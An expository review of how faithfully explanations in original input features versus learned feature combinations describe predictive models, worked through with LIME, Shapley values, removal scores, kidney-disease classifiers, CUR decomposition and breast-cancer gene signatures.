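# Faithfulness of explanations built from original input features versus learned feature combinations

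## Original inputs, learned features and what makes an explanation faithful

A predictive model turns inputs into an output. For example, a lender's model turns the entries of a loan application into a probability of default, and a language model turns the words of a prompt into a guess at the next word. An explanation of such a model is a shorter account of what the output depends on. It can describe this dependence in terms of original inputs or learned features. Original inputs are variables as measured or recorded, each in its own unit, before any model processes them. Learned features are quantities computed from many inputs with weights fitted to data.

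A lender can explain a credit refusal using either original inputs or learned features. In the United States, it must send the applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines this duty in detail. "Three late payments last year" is a reason in original inputs, and the applicant can look up the payments and dispute one that never happened. "Your credit score is 590" draws on much the same file but uses a learned feature, which a scoring company computes from many entries with weights fitted to past borrowers. The score may well predict default better than any single entry does, but the applicant cannot recompute it. Other learned features include principal components (weighted sums of measurements that capture as much of their variation as possible) and the internal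 features that researchers extract from neural networks with sparse autoencoders.

Original inputs do not always give the more faithful explanation, because a model may base its output on quantities it computes from them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a counterexample to its own method, which explains an image classifier by listing the patches of the picture that mattered. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the tint belongs to the whole picture. The average colour, a computed quantity, would explain it.

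### What gets explained, and how

LIME, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input by dropping random words or greying out random image patches, runs the model on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. For a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. This list has to match the model's behaviour only for patients similar to this one. Inputs that matter across the whole model may not matter for this patient, and vice versa, so one patient's list should not be read as a description of the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that a readable explanation of an entire complex model was still hard to produce.

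A single explanation can expose a general fault in a classifier. One classifier in the LIME paper distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME traced a prediction to words like "Posting" and "Host", which plainly have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

LIME selects words afterwards, to explain a model that uses the whole text, while another approach builds the selection into the model. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, describe systems in which one network extracts a few snippets and a second network predicts from those snippets alone. They treat such explanations as faithful by construction, since the second network never receives the rest of the text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in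 *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. They point to attention weights, which researchers had accepted as built-in explanations until tests cast doubt on them. For named inputs the difference between the two approaches is large, because a list of eight blood values includes every input to a model trained on those eight but only summarizes a model trained on two hundred.

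Selecting inputs also differs from scoring them. A selection keeps some inputs unchanged and drops the others, while a scoring method assigns a number to every input. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory and treat the inputs as players who join a game one at a time, with the model's output as the payoff. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the payoff when that input joins, across all possible joining orders. Scores can be turned into a selection by keeping the highest-scoring inputs, but someone has to decide how many to keep. DeYoung and colleagues used the average number of words that human annotators had marked.

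Computing Shapley values requires the model's output when some inputs are absent, but their definition doesn't specify how to obtain it. The choice of method affects whether the result explains the model or the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two methods. The observational method fills in the absent inputs using their statistical relationship to the present ones. The interventional method draws the absent inputs without regard to the present ones. For a linear model, an input's interventional score is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean.

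To see what difference this makes, the team trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people in a US health survey to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, so interventional Shapley values gave body mass index zero credit. Observational Shapley values gave it some credit, and gave the other inputs less, because it correlates with them. The observational result is plainly wrong as a report of what the model computes, but it can help an auditor who wants to know whether a model depends on a forbidden variable through its correlates.

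Two further experiments in the paper favour different scores. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants changed up to ten of their top-ranked entries to the average value, and the predicted log odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from interventional scores. In the second, the team simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a lasso, a regression that drops most of its inputs. Observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes, because the lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and observational scores spread credit to its neighbours. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, which seems right, but the loan experiment is the relevant one for faithfulness to a model. Interventional scores also have a drawback, which *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates with two correlated inputs. Computing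 them involves running the model on combinations of values far from any training data.

### Two kinds of faithfulness, and checking

Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the predictions with nicer-looking highlights and perform better, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model reached its decisions.

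An explanation can be faithful to a model's "reasoning process" in two senses. It has behavioural faithfulness when it correctly predicts how keeping, removing or changing what it names would affect the model's output. It has mechanistic faithfulness when it describes the steps the model uses to compute the output, rather than other steps that would give the same result. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relies on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which would erase this distinction. The assumption is false for computer programs in general, since two sorting programs can return identical lists by different methods.

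Mechanistic claims therefore need evidence from inside the model, and even that may not be enough. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If the model's activations predict which requests it will refuse, then refusal can be read from those activations. If setting the activations to a new value changes the refusal rate, then this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result establishes *the* mechanism of refusal, because other accounts of the model's internals may fit the same results.

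An explanation is checkable when someone other than its author can test it by verifying the values it names, repeating the procedure, or changing something and seeing whether the prediction holds. Finding the explanation sensible does not test it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who could judge its faithfulness by reading it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. One procedure they discuss is forward simulation, in which people receive the input and the explanation and must predict the model's output. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) automate this in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They train a second model to imitate the first, once with explanations and once without, and measure what they call simulatability by how much the explanations improve the imitation.

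Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) note in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* that an explanation that uses every input may be faithful but too complex for anyone to follow. They measure complexity by the entropy of the inputs' shares of credit, which is zero when one input has all the credit and highest when every input has an equal share.

Naming the original inputs in an explanation makes it easy to check whether their values are correct, but no easier to check whether the model used them. For example, a refused loan applicant can confirm from bank statements that three payments were late. To find out whether the lender's model gave those payments any weight, someone has to run it with the payments changed.

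### Removal scores and their disagreements

Most tests of behavioural faithfulness work by removal. The two standard scores come from DeYoung and colleagues. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full input x, and r for the part that the explanation names. Then

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is good, because the named part alone should nearly reproduce the original probability. Comprehensiveness should be high, since deleting the part that mattered should lower that probability substantially. Suppose a model answers "forest" to a question with probability 0.90. The probability is 0.85 with only the named words and 0.30 with those words deleted. Sufficiency is therefore 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.60, so the explanation does well on both measures.

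On a set of movie reviews, the team scored several ways of ranking words, averaging over cuts from the top 1% to the top 50%. Deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for a random ranking. Keeping only the top words lowered it by 0.093 with LIME, 0.097 with attention and 0.330 with a random ranking. Attention agreed better than LIME with the passages that human annotators had marked, so the results are a measured example of the gap Jacovi and Goldberg describe between plausible and faithful explanations.

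The two scores can rank explanations differently. Sun and colleagues compared explanations that list single words with explanations that list pairs of interacting phrases, for two language models on two reasoning tasks. They matched the number of words removed and counted changed predictions instead of drops in probability. Single-word explanations scored better on comprehensiveness, and phrase-pair explanations scored better on sufficiency.

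Shanklin and colleagues prove that this can happen with one model, one input and a fixed set of candidate explanations. They add a third criterion, infidelity, which applies to scores. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict for a perturbation and the actual change. Their model has four inputs and returns 20 when all four are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, using the two top-ranked inputs of each to calculate the removal scores.

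| Scores given to inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion, and any two criteria rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The explanation in the top row exactly reproduces the effect of removing each of the four inputs individually, so its infidelity is zero. But inputs 1 and 2 on their own bring the output to just 1 out of 20, because most of input 1's effect comes from its combination with inputs 3 and 4. This constructed example shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are. The result of Sun and colleagues suggests that they also occur outside constructed examples.

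Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria for faithfulness test different claims. A list of inputs can mean "the output depends on these" or "these are enough". Requiring accuracy doesn't settle which meaning applies, so the choice has to depend on how the explanation will be used. In their credit example, a short credit history and high utilisation (borrowing close to the limit) together raise an applicant's log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley calculation splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. The calculation divides the effect as designed, but this is the wrong list for an applicant looking for mistakes. If the utilisation figure is a clerical error, correcting it alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting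 either listed item, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

All eight of the analysed criteria test an explanation only against the model's outputs, so an explanation could satisfy all of them without describing any of the model's internal steps.

### A model small enough to work by hand

Let a model compute y = 3a + b. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, as it might be for two blood values that usually rise together. Now define two learned features:

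p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (a − b)/√2

Here p is roughly the common level of the two inputs and q is their difference. (They are also the principal components of this data.) Since a = (p + q)/√2 and b = (p − q)/√2, substitution gives

y = 2√2·p + √2·q

The two formulas return the same number for any values of a and b, so both are perfectly faithful to the program's behaviour. They may differ in how faithfully they describe its mechanism. A program that triples a and adds b matches the first formula, while a program that computes p and q and then weights them matches the second. Because the outputs are identical, finding out which program is running would require overwriting an intermediate quantity inside it.

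Problems arise when the explanation is shortened to one term. If it keeps only a, the best-fitting weight for a rises from 3 to 3.9, because b equals 0.9a on average in this data. The error is b − 0.9a, with variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If it keeps only p, the weight of p stays at 2√2, because p and q are uncorrelated. The error is then √2·q, and since q has variance 0.1, the error variance is 0.20. The variance of y is 9 + 1 + 2·3·0.9 = 15.4, so each one-term summary accounts for almost 99% of it, and fit alone barely distinguishes the two.

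Then change the inputs by hand, which breaks the correlation.

| Change | Model moves by | Summary 3.9a predicts | Summary 2√2·p predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| b up by 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| a up by 1 | 3 | 3.9 | 2 |
| both up by 1 | 4 | 3.9 | 4 |
| a up by 1, b down by 1 | 2 | 3.9 | 0 |

If b alone rises by 1, the model's output changes by 1. The summary in the named input predicts no change, which is 1 too small, and the summary in the learned feature predicts a change of 2, which is 1 too large. A summary that fits the data well can therefore still be wrong under intervention, whether it uses an original input or a learned feature. The size of the error depends on how the inputs change. The summary in p is exact when both inputs rise together, as they mostly do in the data, and least accurate when they move apart.

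The refitted weight of 3.9 reflects the data as well as the model. Only 3 of it is the effect of a; the other 0.9 is the effect of b, included because a and b are correlated. Keeping the weight at 3 would correctly predict the effect of any change in a alone, but the error variance on the data would be 1 instead of 0.19. Shapley values show the same distinction. At a = 1 and b = 1, the interventional version assigns 3 to a and 1 to b, which are the model's own weights, while the observational version assigns 2.1 and 1.9. A new model trained on a alone would be 3.9a, and the formula would describe that model exactly under every intervention on its one input.

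The same gap appears in systems far too large to work through by hand. Joshi and colleagues describe how, in language models, a simple classifier can detect a concept from the activations with high accuracy, but pushing the activations in the direction the classifier uses does not reliably change the model's behaviour.

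## Eight named measurements against 27 principal components in kidney disease

Researchers have trained models to detect chronic kidney disease both on named measurements and on principal components of the same patient records. In 2023 Islam and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.9916 for a model they described as trained on principal components, but their reduced data still consisted of named clinical variables, which principal component analysis does not produce. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (Yang and Zhao, 2026) repeated the work and treated components and named fields as separate conditions.

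Yang and Zhao used the same public file of 400 patient records, 250 from patients with kidney disease and 150 from patients without it. Each record has 24 fields. Eleven are numeric, such as serum creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood), and 13 are categorical, such as hypertension (yes or no) and albumin in the urine (on a scale from 0 to 5). They set aside 120 records as a holdout and used the other 280 to train and choose models. They had seen the holdout labels in an earlier version of the analysis, so they don't present the holdout as a fresh test.

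### Building components and selecting fields

Principal component analysis needs a table of numbers without gaps, so the procedure first fills in missing values and gives every level of a categorical field its own column of zeros and ones. The specific gravity of urine, for example, has five levels in this file and becomes five columns. In total, the 24 fields become 47 columns. The procedure then rescales each column to mean 0 and variance 1.

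The first principal component is the weighted sum of the 47 columns that varies most from patient to patient, among all weighted sums whose squared weights add up to 1. Each later component is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. Yang and Zhao kept the smallest number of components that accounted for at least 95% of the total variance. On the 280 records this took 27 components, which accounted for 95.96%. This is a small reduction, because at most 34 components vary at all. The columns made from each of the 13 categorical fields add up to 1, so one column per field is redundant.

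This procedure doesn't use the diagnosis. In the two-input example of the previous section, the common level p has variance 1.9 and the difference q has variance 0.1, so p alone reaches 95% of the total variance. The rule would therefore drop q, even if a disease depended only on the difference between the two blood values. The encoding also affects the result, because it gives specific gravity five units of variance and serum creatinine only one, for no medical reason.

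The selection procedure does use the diagnosis. It scores each field by its mutual information with the diagnosis, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a field X and a diagnosis Y,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. (For numeric fields the sum becomes an integral, which software estimates from the sample.) The score is zero if the field and the diagnosis are independent. It cannot exceed the uncertainty in the diagnosis itself, which is 0.95 bits when 250 patients out of 400 have the disease.

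Yang and Zhao kept the eight fields with the highest scores and left their values unchanged. They took the number from Islam and colleagues, who had kept 30% of their variables; 30% of 24 is 7.2, which they rounded up. On the 280 records the eight fields were:

- serum creatinine
- sodium
- hemoglobin
- packed cell volume (the share of the blood's volume that red cells take up)
- red blood cell count
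- specific gravity of the urine
- albumin in the urine
- hypertension

Hemoglobin, packed cell volume and red blood cell count overlap heavily, since all three fall in anemia. The procedure keeps them all because it scores each field alone and has no penalty for repetition. Scoring each field alone can also miss a field that matters only in combination with another, like short credit history and high utilisation in Shanklin and colleagues' credit example.

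### Accuracy barely separates them

Yang and Zhao combined three sets of inputs (all 24 fields, the components, and the eight fields) with nine classifiers and three ways of handling missing values. They tested each combination by cross-validation, splitting the 280 records into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. They did this three times, which gave 15 accuracy scores per combination. They recomputed the components and repeated the field selection within each training set, so the test records could not influence either.

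Below are the top-ranked models for each set of inputs, among those that kept all the records.

| Inputs | Classifier | Cross-validated accuracy (mean) | Standard deviation across folds | Holdout accuracy | Holdout errors out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight selected fields | Extra trees | 0.9869 | 0.0218 | 0.9833 | 2 |
| All 24 fields | Extra trees | 0.9905 | 0.0133 | 0.9750 | 3 |
| 27 components | Random forest | 0.9940 | 0.0087 | 0.9917 | 1 |

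The three means differ by at most 0.0071, less than the smallest standard deviation. The holdout results differ by one or two patients. An exact 95% interval for holdout accuracy is 0.9411 to 0.9980 for the eight-field model and 0.9544 to 0.9998 for the component model.

Besides their inputs, the models in the table differ in their algorithms and their handling of missing data. Extra trees and random forests both average 300 decision trees, which sort patients by a series of cut-offs. Extra trees draw candidate cut-offs at random, while a random forest searches for the best ones. The two extra-trees models filled in missing numeric values from the five most similar patients, while the random forest used the median. Any of these differences could explain the component model's small lead.

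When the classifier is held fixed, the components do help in some cases. With XGBoost, for which Islam and colleagues had reported an advantage from components, cross-validated accuracy was 0.9738 on all 24 fields and 0.9893 on the components. Components also raised the accuracy of several other classifiers by about 0.01 to 0.04, hardly changed that of extra trees, and lowered that of logistic regression. But both XGBoost models classified all 120 holdout patients correctly, and the components' advantage almost disappears when each set of inputs is used with its best classifier.

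Choosing the highest-scoring of many models also overstates its accuracy. Yang and Zhao corrected for this by repeating the whole model selection inside each training set and scoring only the chosen model on the remaining records. Accuracy was then 0.9869 with the components and 0.9845 with either the eight fields or all 24. They also reran the study with three other random splits. Across all four splits, the component model had the highest cross-validated accuracy in three and the highest holdout accuracy in only one.

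This dataset is a weak test of whether one kind of input predicts better, because almost any approach predicts well on it. Doctors use serum creatinine and urinary albumin to diagnose and stage the disease, so a model that has these fields is partly recovering the diagnosis from measurements used to make it. When Yang and Zhao removed the kidney-function, urine and blood-cell fields together, the accuracy of the 24-field model fell to 0.8917. The results show that using only eight named inputs lowers accuracy very little here, but not that those inputs explain the component model, which may reach the same diagnoses in another way.

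### A stable list, within one dataset

A list of selected fields would be a poor guide if small changes in the set of patients altered it. Yang and Zhao repeated the selection in 60 training sets, 15 from each of the four random splits, and measured agreement with the Nogueira index, which is 1 when every selection is identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. The index was 0.902 when missing values were filled with medians and 0.875 when they were filled from similar patients. Each filling method produced only six distinct lists across the 60 training sets.

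Serum creatinine, hemoglobin, packed cell volume, red blood cell count and specific gravity appeared in all of these lists. Albumin and hypertension appeared in at least 95% of them, so seven of the eight places were nearly always the same. The eighth varied more, with sodium appearing in 53% to 77% of the lists.

Feature selection is not usually this stable, because correlated inputs can replace one another on a list without any loss of accuracy. It probably helped that there were only 24 candidates and that the procedure scored each one separately, so all three overlapping blood fields could be selected, whereas a lasso might have kept only one. It probably also helped that the 60 training sets overlapped heavily. They all came from the same 400 patients, so a list from another hospital could look different.

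### What eight names guarantee

The eight-field model cannot use any other field, so two patients with the same values in those eight get the same prediction even if their blood urea or diabetes status differs. Anyone can confirm this by checking the model's inputs, without studying its internals. Dropping principal components gives no such assurance. Each of the 27 that remain can draw on all 47 columns, so a prediction may still depend on every field in the record.

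The guarantee does not cover information that a dropped field shares with a kept one. Blood urea and serum creatinine both rise when the kidneys filter less, so the eight-field model can still respond to whatever raised a patient's urea.

The names also don't show how the model uses the fields. The eight values feed 300 trees, but the list leaves out the trees' cut-offs and combinations, and whether a high value counts for or against the disease. A list of the 27 components would be just as incomplete for the component model, though it would correctly name what the forest receives. In the terms of the previous section, that list would be a mechanistically faithful account of the model's first step, but a doctor would need the full table of weights to check it against a patient's chart.

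Yang and Zhao's tests on the 24-field model show that readers can learn little from a field's name about how the model uses it. Hypertension had the largest average Shapley value of any field, but retraining the model without it lowered accuracy by only 0.0012. Removing specific gravity caused the largest loss, 0.0238, which was still within the variation between folds. Diabetes had the third-largest Shapley value but is not among the eight selected fields. Removing serum creatinine and blood urea together lowered the 24-field model's accuracy by 0.0012. The eight-field selection procedure had chosen creatinine every time, but the same removal lowered its accuracy by only 0.0024 when it could pick replacements.

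Shapley values divide one trained model's predictions among the fields, while retraining without a field tests whether the others can replace it. These fields overlap so much that the others often can, so a field may influence many predictions and still be dispensable.

### When the blank is informative

Whether a field was recorded can also inform a model. Patients with kidney disease were missing an average of 3.63 of the 24 fields, compared with 0.69 for patients without it. Yang and Zhao trained classifiers using only 24 yes-or-no indicators of which fields were missing. Logistic regression reached an ROC area of 0.854 and extra trees 0.878. The ROC area is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

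Three of the eight selected fields have this pattern strongly.

| Field | Missing, patients with the disease (of 250) | Missing, patients without it (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Red blood cell count | 124 | 7 |
| Sodium | 82 | 5 |
| Packed cell volume | 67 | 4 |

Knowing only whether the red blood cell count is missing removes 0.19 of the 0.95 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis, as calculated with the mutual-information formula.

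Filling in missing values doesn't necessarily remove this information. Median filling gives every patient without a red blood cell count the same number, and a tree can isolate the patients with exactly that number using two cut-offs. Filling from similar patients leaves a less obvious trace, but Yang and Zhao warn that any model trained on filled-in data may still benefit from the pattern of missing values, and that this pattern is unlikely to hold at hospitals that order tests differently.

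Missing data may even have influenced which fields were selected. The selection procedure fills in missing values before it scores the fields, so a field could score well partly because its values are missing more often in one group than in the other. When Yang and Zhao used only complete records, blood urea took sodium's usual place among the eight. Blood urea is missing about equally often in patients with and without the disease. This is suggestive at most, because the complete records also come from a different mix of patients. Of the 280 training records, only 112 were complete, and 31 of those were from patients with the disease.

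Which values are missing seems to be informative in this file, but less so than the measurements themselves. Eight combinations of inputs and classifier classified every complete record correctly in cross-validation, and those records have no blanks that could have helped. The missing-value indicators alone reached an accuracy of about 0.82, compared with 0.625 for always guessing "disease".

An explanation in named inputs can name the right input but mislead the reader about why it mattered. If a model's report lists "packed cell volume" as a reason for a diagnosis, the reader will assume that the value was abnormal. But the laboratory may never have measured it, and the model may have reacted to the number filled in for the missing value. A doctor who looks up the packed cell volume will find the blank, which is harder to detect from a component score because the filled-in number is only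 one part of a sum over 47 columns.

### Describing a table by its own columns

Mutual information chooses fields for predicting the diagnosis. The CUR decomposition, a method from numerical mathematics, instead summarizes the table itself, using original columns in place of components. In *Relative-Error CUR Matrix Decompositions*, Drineas, Mahoney and Muthukrishnan (2007) wanted an approximation nearly as good as the one components provide, but made of columns a practitioner would recognize. They wanted to avoid factors such as (1/2)age − (1/√2)height + (1/2)income.

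Let A be a table with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. The best approximation that uses only k components, A_k, comes from the singular value decomposition, the calculation that also yields principal components when the columns have mean zero. A CUR decomposition writes

A ≈ C · U · R

where C consists of a few actual columns of A, R of a few actual rows, and U is a small table of weights that connects them. Finding the best set of columns by brute force quickly becomes impractical, as Hamm and Huang (2019), in *Perspectives on CUR Decompositions*, point out. Even choosing eight columns out of 24 allows 735,471 sets.

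Drineas and colleagues instead draw columns at random, with probabilities that favour the important ones. The probability for column j is its leverage score,

ℓ_j = (1/k) · (v₁ⱼ² + v₂ⱼ² + … + v_kⱼ²)

where v₁ⱼ is the weight of column j in the first component, v₂ⱼ its weight in the second, and so on. The scores add up to 1. *CUR from a Sparse Optimization Viewpoint* (2010) interprets them as the influence of each column on the best low-rank fit.

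Adding a third input, c, to the two from the previous section shows how this works. Input c has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with a and b. The components are then (a + b)/√2 with variance 1.9, c with variance 1, and (a − b)/√2 with variance 0.1. For k = 2, the leverage scores are 1/4 for a, 1/4 for b and 1/2 for c. Input c scores highest because no other column can replace it, while a and b can largely replace each other.

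The best approximation with two components leaves a variance of 0.1 unexplained. Columns a and c leave 0.19, the part of b's variance that a does not explain. Columns a and b leave 1, because they contain no information about c. The usual error measure is the square root of the total squared error, so the error is 1.38 times as large with a and c as with the two components, and 3.16 times as large with a and b.

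The main theorem of Drineas and colleagues bounds this ratio. Let A′ be the best reconstruction of the whole table from the chosen columns. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖A − A′‖ ≤ (1 + ε) · ‖A − A_k‖

provided the number of columns is of the order of k · log k · log(1/δ) / ε². A similar bound holds when the method selects rows too. The price of using real columns is that more than k of them are needed, and the theorem's number can be very large. For k = 5 and an error within 10% of the best, the expression gives roughly 800 columns even before the factor for δ and the constant. This says nothing useful about a table with 47 columns. The theorem is meant for tables with many thousands, and even there *A Scalable CUR Matrix Decomposition Algorithm* (2012) criticized the existing methods for needing too many columns and rows.

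Leverage scores, like principal components, are computed without the diagnosis, so a column with high leverage is important for reconstructing the table but may be useless for predicting disease. *Algorithmic and Statistical Perspectives on Large-Scale Data Analysis* (2010) describes a point with high leverage as probably informative if it is not an error. CUR columns therefore explain a dataset, and they explain a model only if it is trained on them.

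Part of CUR is still hard to read. Its middle table, U, can link every chosen column to every chosen row, so a reader has many more weights to make sense of than in the singular value decomposition, where the middle table has one number per component and zeros elsewhere.

### Eigengenes and common causes

The case for using actual columns of the data came largely from genetics. Researchers who apply the singular value decomposition to gene measurements call the resulting components "eigengenes", a name that makes it easy to mistake them for genes. Drineas and colleagues object that biologists understand a single gene much better than a weighted sum of 6,000. They cite three biologists who had called such vectors "completely artificial" and asked for a basis made of actual measurements. Hamm and Huang imagine a researcher who is looking for genes that indicate cancer risk and learns that two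 components contain most of the information in the data. Each component mixes all the genes, so the researcher still doesn't know which ones to investigate.

The lecture slides *CUR decomposition* (Cameron, 2021) give an older and more harmful example. The psychologist Charles Spearman computed the first principal component of a set of mental tests and treated it as a real entity, the "general intelligence factor". Others then ranked people on this single scale, and Cameron links such uses of data analysis to involuntary sterilization in Virginia.

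A component can, however, track a real cause that no single column measures. In the 2000 work summarized on Alter Lab's *singular value decomposition* page, significant eigengenes could be associated, after normalization and sorting, with the genome-wide effects of regulators, which change the activity of many genes together. Such a component corresponds to something in the cell that a list of a few genes would describe only partially.

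A combination of columns can track a hidden cause more closely than any single column does. Suppose a hidden cause z has variance 1, and each of ten columns equals z plus independent noise, also with variance 1. Each column has a correlation of 0.71 with z. The first principal component weights all ten equally, so most of the noise cancels and the correlation rises to 0.95. Averaging three columns gives only 0.87. If a model's output follows z, an explanation that names one column misses much of the information the model uses.

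In the kidney records, a component that combines hemoglobin, packed cell volume and red blood cell count might track anemia better than any one of them does, because failing kidneys cause anemia, which lowers all three. But the existence of a component is not evidence that a single cause lies behind it. When all the columns in a set are positively correlated, the first component gives each of them a positive weight, whatever produced the correlations. For this reason, Spearman's component could not establish that general intelligence exists.

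To tell whether a component reflects an underlying cause or is just a convenient sum of fields, someone has to change the sum without changing the cause, or vice versa, or measure the cause independently. A blood transfusion, for example, raises all three blood fields without changing the kidneys. It would change a component that combines those fields and mislead a model that used the component as a sign of kidney function. A model that relied on hemoglobin alone would also be misled, but its explanation would at least name the value that the transfusion had changed.

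The common-cause reply is also more convincing for the first few components than for later ones. *Randomized algorithms for matrices and data* (2011) compares the components of a DNA dataset found by a fast approximate method with the exact ones. From the second component onward, the absolute correlations were 0.999, 0.996, 0.930, 0.523, 0.420 and 0.255. When several components have nearly equal variance, a small disturbance can mix them, so that an approximate component partly resembles several exact ones without matching any. Yang and Zhao tested the stability of their eight fields but not that of their 27 components. The components may well predict equally well in every training set, but a further test would be needed to show whether the twentieth component is the same quantity each time.

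## Breast-cancer gene lists that predict equally well but barely overlap

The kidney study chose eight of 24 fields and got nearly the same list every time. Selection is much harder in studies of gene activity, which may have thousands of candidate inputs and fewer than a hundred patients. Several teams have used microarrays, which measure how active each gene is in a tissue sample, to predict which breast cancers will spread. Local treatment alone cures about 60 to 70% of patients whose cancer has not reached the lymph nodes, so a reliable prediction could spare many of them chemotherapy.

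In 2002 van 't Veer and colleagues published a list of 70 genes for this purpose. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) describes the 2002 team's method. In 78 patients, the team calculated the correlation between each gene's activity and whether the cancer had spread within five years, then built a classifier from the 70 genes with the strongest correlations. They tested it on 19 other patients, and a follow-up study of 295 tumors confirmed that it predicted survival.

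In 2005, a team in Rotterdam published a list of 76 genes from a study of 286 patients, none of whom had received drug treatment after surgery. The team analyzed tumors with and without estrogen receptors separately. In each group, it ranked genes by how strongly their activity was related to the time until the cancer spread, averaged the ranking over 400 resampled versions of the training data, and added genes from the top until accuracy stopped improving. In 171 patients outside the training data, the test flagged 52 of the 56 whose cancer spread within five years and cleared 55 of the 115 whose cancer did not.

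The two lists share three genes. Two random lists would share less than one on average, so the overlap isn't pure chance, but it is very small for two lists with the same purpose. This is partly because the teams used different microarrays, and only 38 of the 76 genes were on the array used for the earlier list. Their patients and statistical methods also differed.

### Many lists from one group of patients

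Ein-Dor and colleagues removed those differences by applying van 't Veer's method repeatedly to van 't Veer's data. They had 96 patients and 5,852 genes to work with. No single gene predicted the outcome very well, but 1,234 genes showed some correlation with it, of which about 10% should be false positives.

They ranked the genes on 77 of the original 78 training patients and built classifiers from consecutive groups of 70. Seven lower-ranked groups, including genes 701 to 770, predicted as well as the top 70. They then repeated the procedure with 1,000 random divisions of the patients into 77 for training and 19 for testing. In more than 70% of the divisions, at least one lower-ranked group matched or beat the top 70, and on average about four did. A single test on 19 patients can't detect a modest difference, since one error changes the accuracy by five percentage points. Repeating the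 test helps, but every division reuses the same 96 patients.

The top 70 genes also changed with the choice of patients. Any two training sets of 77 had at least 58 patients in common, yet their lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. Sampling patients with replacement to imitate independent groups reduced the average overlap to 12.2 genes, compared with about 0.8 expected by chance.

The lists barely overlap because many genes correlate with the outcome almost equally strongly. The highest-ranked genes had correlations of between 0.3 and 0.5, and with 77 patients each correlation has a random error of about 0.1. The ranking therefore changes substantially in a new group of patients, and a gene ranked around 1,000 can reach the top 70. A later calculation suggested that breast-cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to overlap by half.

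### Random genes also predict survival

If so many genes are informative, a list chosen at random might also work. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this on 295 patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute. For each set of genes, they computed the first principal component, split the patients at its median, and compared survival in the two halves. They first tested three sets with no evident connection to cancer: genes that respond to laughter after a meal, genes linked to social defeat in mice, and genes that vary with a skin cell's location on the body. All three were significantly associated with survival.

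They then compared each of 47 published breast-cancer lists with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Only 18 of the 47 predicted survival better than 95% of their random counterparts, and 11 did worse than the median random set. In a second group of patients, only about 30% of the published lists beat 95% of their random counterparts. Over 90% of the random sets with more than 100 genes were associated with survival at the usual 0.05 level, as were 26% of individual genes.

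This comparison tests the lists, not the published models, because it replaces each model's weights with a principal component. The Rotterdam team had run a similar control and got a different result. Its random 76-gene sets had an average ROC area of 0.515, barely better than chance, while its chosen list reached 0.694. The two studies used different patients, endpoints and ways of combining genes. Their results may differ partly because a principal component averages out noise across many genes, while the Rotterdam method fitted a weight for each gene on 80 patients or fewer.

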